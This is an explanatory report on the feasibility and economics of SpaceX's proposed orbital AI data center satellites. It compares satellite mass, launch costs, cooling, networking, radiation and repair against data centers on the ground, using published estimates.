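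The AI1 satellite is built around a simplified version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 AI chips into one computer. Musk expects this version to be cheaper than the standard one and plans to use it on the ground as well. There are two power figures for the satellite, 120 and 150 kilowatts. The lower figure fits Musk's numbers for the earlier GB300, since 72 chips at 1.6 kilowatts of IT power each use about 115 kilowatts.

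*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) lists the satellites as 70 to 75 meters in size. That is about the length of a Boeing 747. To reach 100 kilowatts per ton, each satellite could weigh no more than 1.2 to 1.5 tons, including its chips, solar panels and radiators.

At 120 to 150 kilowatts each, the million satellites would together provide 120 to 150 GW. If SpaceX added 100 GW a year, it would use up the license in about a year and a half. At the rate Musk forecasts for 2031, it would do so in a few months. He would need either far more powerful satellites or a much larger license.

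### Starship so far

Canales reported on December 1 that Starship had reached orbit twice. In August, Musk told investors that two flights of Starship's third version had gone well and that he considered the heat shield, "arguably the single biggest problem", solved. He saw no remaining technical obstacle to full and rapid reuse.

SpaceX still has to show that it can do this routinely. It plans to catch both returning stages with arms on the launch tower, so the rocket would not need landing legs and would return to where it can fly again. In August, Musk hoped to catch the upper stage on the next flight, tentatively at the end of that month. In late October, SpaceX planned to try to catch both stages on the flight after that quarter's results, according to מנדזיצקי (2026), in *SpaceX עברה לרווח של 4.4 מיליארד דולר, וה-AI מוביל*.

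Musk forecasts at least one flight a day by about August 2027, and whether SpaceX achieves this is the best early test of the larger plan. At 100 to 200 tons per flight, 365 flights a year could carry 37,000 to 73,000 tons, enough for 3.7 to 7.3 GW of computing if SpaceX used every flight for AI satellites. That is less than a tenth of 100 GW.

Canales counted about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators had approved or cleared across three sites. SpaceX told investors before its stock market listing that putting 100 GW a year into orbit would take thousands of launches. By Musk's figures, 145 flights could carry 1.5 to 2.9 GW. On the October call, he was "highly confident" of adding 10 GW in 2027, nearly all of which would have to be on the ground.

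## Objections to orbital data centers and the replies

Much of the dispute over orbital data centers is about how much the satellites weigh. Musk's plan assumes 10 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt of computing.

### What a kilowatt weighs

Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, estimated a specific mass of 34 to 59 kg/kW. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, added up the parts of a one-megawatt satellite in an orbit so sunny that it needs no battery:

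| Part | Kilograms per kilowatt of IT power |
|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 |
| Radiators | 12.5 |
| Structure, propulsion, shielding, communications and chip packaging | 5–30 |
| Total | 34–59 |

For his cost calculations he used about 40 kg/kW, four times Musk's figure. At that weight, 100 GW of satellites would weigh four million tons instead of one million. Starship would have to fly 20,000 to 40,000 times a year, or once every 13 to 26 minutes. The research firm Morningstar called even one million tons "well beyond any near-term planning horizon", according to the trade magazine R&D World.

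Even the best solar panels and radiators in the ranges Turyshev surveyed would not get down to 10 kg/kW. He assumed panels that produce 100 watts per kilogram and radiators that weigh 5 kilograms per square meter. The best values in his ranges are 165 watts per kilogram and 2 kilograms per square meter. With those values, and ignoring all losses and aging, his formula gives about 12 kg/kW for the panels and radiators alone.

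On the other hand, 40 kg/kW may be too high for a company that builds satellites by the thousand. In a Google study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimated that a recent satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet network weighs 575 kilograms and gets about 28 kilowatts from its panels, or roughly 20 kg/kW. But this ratio is based on solar power rather than computing power, and the satellite carries neither a rack of AI chips nor the radiators to cool one. SpaceX would have to halve the ratio while adding both.

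The satellites also need the right orbit. By Turyshev's formulas, batteries and extra panels would add roughly 15 kg/kW in an ordinary low orbit. Dawn-dusk orbits avoid this added mass, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think terawatts of computing could fit in them. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) are more doubtful in *To Boldly Go*, a SemiAnalysis study. They cite estimates that all low orbits together have room for between 100,000 and somewhat over a million satellites, and dawn-dusk orbits account for a small part of that room.

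### What a kilogram can cost

Turyshev then calculated how much an operator could spend per kilogram before orbit became more expensive than the ground. He put the buildings, power equipment and cooling of a data center on Earth at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. He left out the chips, since both options need them. At 40 kg/kW:

$10,000 ÷ 40 = $250 per kilogram

$40,000 ÷ 40 = $1,000 per kilogram

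This allowance must cover both building and launching the satellite. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 is $74 million for up to 22 tons, or about $3,360 per kilogram, so the launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times the whole allowance. At Musk's 10 kg/kW, the allowance would be $1,000 to $4,000 per kilogram, so making satellites lighter helps as much as making rockets cheaper.

Using the top of the ground cost range favors orbit. Nishball and colleagues put sites with grid power or their own generators at $12,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt, which leaves an allowance of $300 to $500 per kilogram. But the calculation omits the electricity bill that a satellite avoids. Five years of power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $4,400 per kilowatt, which would add $110 per kilogram to the allowance. Ground stations, operations and early failures would reduce it. If satellites failed at a rate of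 10% a year, each unit of computing delivered over five years would cost 27% more.

Musk's best reply is that launch costs should be judged by Starship, not Falcon 9. R&D World reports that Starship's recent test flights cost around $100 million each, and Musk's target is $10 million. With 100 tons on board, meeting that target would cut the launch cost from $1,000 per kilogram to $100. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that SpaceX's own cost could fall to about $60 per kilogram if it used each part of the rocket ten times, and to $15 if it used each part a hundred times. The minimum is about $8 per kilogram, the cost of the fuel.

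They also projected launch prices from SpaceX's history, in which the price per kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. If that continued, around 180 Starship flights a year would bring the price below $200 per kilogram by about 2035. Launching a Starlink-type satellite would then cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its five-year life, roughly the same as the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that American data centers pay each year for electricity.

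This comparison covers only the costs of launch and electricity, leaving out the chips, the buildings on the ground and the cost of building the satellite. It also uses Starlink's figure of 20 kg/kW. At 40 kg/kW, launch would cost $1,600 a year.

Satellites are expensive to build as well as to launch. Nishball and colleagues estimated that a small 2026 data center with 16 Nvidia B300 chips and 30.5 kilowatts of IT power would cost $3.1 million in orbit and $382,000 on the ground, excluding the computers. Launch accounts for $1.6 million of the orbital figure. Even if SpaceX launched it for free, the satellite would cost about four times as much as the ground facility, and it would last five years instead of fifteen. Cheaper rockets are therefore not enough unless solar panels, radiators and satellite assembly also become much cheaper.

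In their full comparison, which also covers chips, financing, operations and spares, a chip-hour costs $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground. In their main forecast, the difference shrinks to about 30% by the early 2030s and disappears around 2040 (the late 2030s in their headline). They think the first large orbital data centers could make sense before then, perhaps around 2030. The forecast is already optimistic, because it assumes that engineers largely solve the radiation and repair problems and that launch, radiators and solar panels all get much cheaper.

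Nishball and colleagues also modeled Musk's claim that data center capacity on the ground can't grow fast enough. In this "Elon Musk case", additions of ground capacity peak in 2028 and stay low for decades while his Terafab factory produces chips. The costs of orbital and ground data centers then nearly meet by the early 2030s, still later than Musk's deadline of 2028 or early 2029.

They don't expect power on Earth to run short that way. They estimate that data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, as higher prices make more expensive sources of power worth using. They expect chips to run short first, which would hold back orbital data centers just as much as those on Earth.

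### Cooling

Space is cold, but a vacuum can't carry heat away as air and water do on Earth. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate that follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = AσT⁴

Here P is the heat in watts, A the radiating surface in square meters, T its temperature in kelvins, and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. For a satellite that has to get rid of 120 kilowatts:

| Radiator temperature | Heat radiated per square meter | Surface needed |
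|---|---|---|
| 370 K (97 °C) | 1,063 watts | 113 square meters |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 459 watts | 261 square meters |

A flat panel radiates from both sides, so at 370 K a panel of about 56 square meters would be enough. That is much smaller than the solar panels such a satellite needs. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so running the radiator 10% hotter reduces the area needed by almost a third.

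Musk has claimed that AI chips can run at 370 K (van Berkel, 2026, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*). The radiator has to be cooler than the chips for heat to flow into it, and Turyshev assumed a radiator temperature of 350 K. He also allowed for imperfect surfaces, heat from the Sun and Earth, and the power used by the rest of the satellite. He calculated that the radiators would need 2,500 square meters per megawatt of computing, or 300 square meters for 120 kilowatts. At his figure of 12.5 kg/kW, the radiators alone would weigh more than Musk allows for the entire satellite.

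Nishball and colleagues point out that the International Space Station's radiators remove only 70 kilowatts of heat and cost $340 million to $500 million, though that technology is 30 years old. Van Berkel, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, considers it plausible to cool 100 kilowatts without pumps or chillers. Cooling is therefore possible, and the drawback is mostly the weight it adds.

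### Networking

Training the largest models is harder to move to orbit than running them, because thousands of racks have to share results throughout training. Van Berkel compared a ground data center of 8,000 racks, about 1 GW, with 8,000 satellites that each carry roughly one rack's worth of computing. In his example, every rack holds a copy of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and processes a different share of the data. After each step, the racks have to average their results before they can continue.

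On the ground, layers of switches give every rack fast paths to all the others. The satellites would instead pass data by laser to their four or six nearest neighbors, which would relay it onward. To measure the difference, he divided each network in half and calculated how much data could cross the middle:

| | Ground | Satellites in a flat grid | Satellites in a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data crossing the middle (terabytes per second) | 28,800 | 2.25 | 10 |
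| Delay across the network (microseconds) | 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

He estimated that the racks do about 500,000 operations for each byte that crosses. At that ratio, the cube of satellites could do 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, compared with about 2 × 10²¹ for the ground data center. Training would be 400 times slower in the cube and about 1,800 times slower in the flat grid.

These results depend heavily on the speed of the laser links. Van Berkel assumed 100 gigabits per second, the speed of Starlink's lasers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose flying satellites 100 to 200 meters apart, where links could carry about 10 terabits per second, and they have sent 800 gigabits per second across a laboratory bench. Links a hundred times faster would shrink the cube's disadvantage from a factor of 400 to about 4, not counting the longer delays. Processing more data between averaging steps would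 shrink it further. But thousands of satellites would have to hold formation and keep their beams aligned throughout. Van Berkel calls his model crude, but he still finds competitive frontier training in orbit within two to three years "not credible" and considers even ten years optimistic.

He is much more positive about inference, because a satellite that holds a whole model hardly needs the slow links to other satellites. This fits Musk's reply that most AI computing will be inference. The largest models would still be trained on the ground, at least for now, but satellites could serve most of the market if Musk is right about the proportions.

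Inference still has to send its answers to Earth, so Turyshev considers interactive services poor candidates for orbit. Text needs little data, though. He calculated that a 100-kilowatt satellite with one fast laser link could exchange up to 148 gigabytes with the ground per kilowatt-hour of computing. By Nishball and colleagues' figures, a B300 produces about 5,100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, which works out to about 40 megabytes of text per kilowatt-hour. The link could carry more than a thousand times as much, which leaves room for long prompts and images, but video is harder. Relaying a signal between satellites can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way, which a chatbot user would barely notice.

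### Radiation and repair

Radiation in orbit can wear out a chip over years or flip single bits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested both effects by putting Trillium, one of Google's AI chips, in a proton beam. They expected a chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum to receive about 750 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in five years. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, and the rest of the chip kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested.

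That is encouraging, but the dose depends on the shielding. Turyshev gives a five-year dose of about 5,000 rads at 600 kilometers behind a few millimeters of aluminum, well above the level at which the memory began to show irregularities. Doses rise with altitude, and SpaceX wants to put nearly all its satellites above 600 kilometers. Thicker shielding would help but add weight.

Flipped bits are a bigger problem for training than for inference. The Google team measured about one undetected error per 17 rads of radiation, or roughly nine per chip per year. For a chip handling one request a second, that would spoil about one answer in three million. A training run on 100,000 such chips would have about a hundred errors an hour, and any of them could spread to the whole model when the racks average their results.

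Some chips will also fail outright. On Earth, 3 to 6% of AI chips need a technician each year, according to Nishball and colleagues. That adds up to 14 to 27% over five years. Musk's answer is to run the chips on the ground first, which should catch manufacturing defects but can't prevent later wear or radiation damage.

The simplest remedy for chip failures in orbit is to launch spares. Nishball and colleagues allow for 20% extra chips in orbit, compared with up to 5% on the ground. The spares and radiation outages together raise the cost of orbital computing by 26%. Without that increase, computing in orbit would still cost about three and a half times as much as on the ground today, so the difficulty of repair is a smaller obstacle than the price of the satellite.

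### Pollution and astronomy

Musk's cost estimates don't include the satellites' effects on the atmosphere or astronomy. Satellites that last five years must then re-enter the atmosphere, where most of their aluminum burns up into fine particles. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tons of re-entering satellites a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 °C and affected the ozone hole. Launching a million tons a year would eventually mean a hundred times as much re-entering. The satellites' heat would also interfere with infrared telescopes, and stray radio signals from Starlink already reach radio telescopes.

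### What SpaceX told investors

Before selling shares to the public in 2026, SpaceX warned that its orbital computing plans "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure helps protect them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX's managers believe.

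SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that AI satellites at scale need a fully reusable Starship to be "economically compelling". The company says it could still launch early AI satellites with a partly reusable Starship, but more slowly and at higher cost. It also warns that failed components could permanently reduce capacity, and that Starship would need a waiver from aviation regulators to return to its launch site.

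R&D World quotes SpaceX saying that the timeline for 100 GW in orbit "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Musk is far more definite. *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in November he was aiming for a first launch in the third quarter of 2027 and massive scale by 2029. His record with such dates is mixed. xAI built the first 100,000-chip stage of Colossus in 122 days. But he also said Tesla's robotaxis would reach half the American population by the end of 2025, and at that point they were still confined to part of Austin.

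Musk also has a large financial interest in the idea. He controls SpaceX, which launches far more mass than the rest of the world combined, and launching a million tons a year at $200 per kilogram would bring in $200 billion. Nishball and colleagues report that he could also receive up to 302 million SpaceX shares, which they valued at $30 billion to $60 billion, for delivering 100 terawatts a year of data centers beyond Earth. That is a thousand times the 100 GW goal, so the award probably has little influence on what he says about 2029. His existing stake in SpaceX matters more and is a good reason to check his figures against independent ones. But SpaceX would be launching the satellites for itself, so he would also lose money if they were unprofitable. The company is still spending billions on data centers on the ground.
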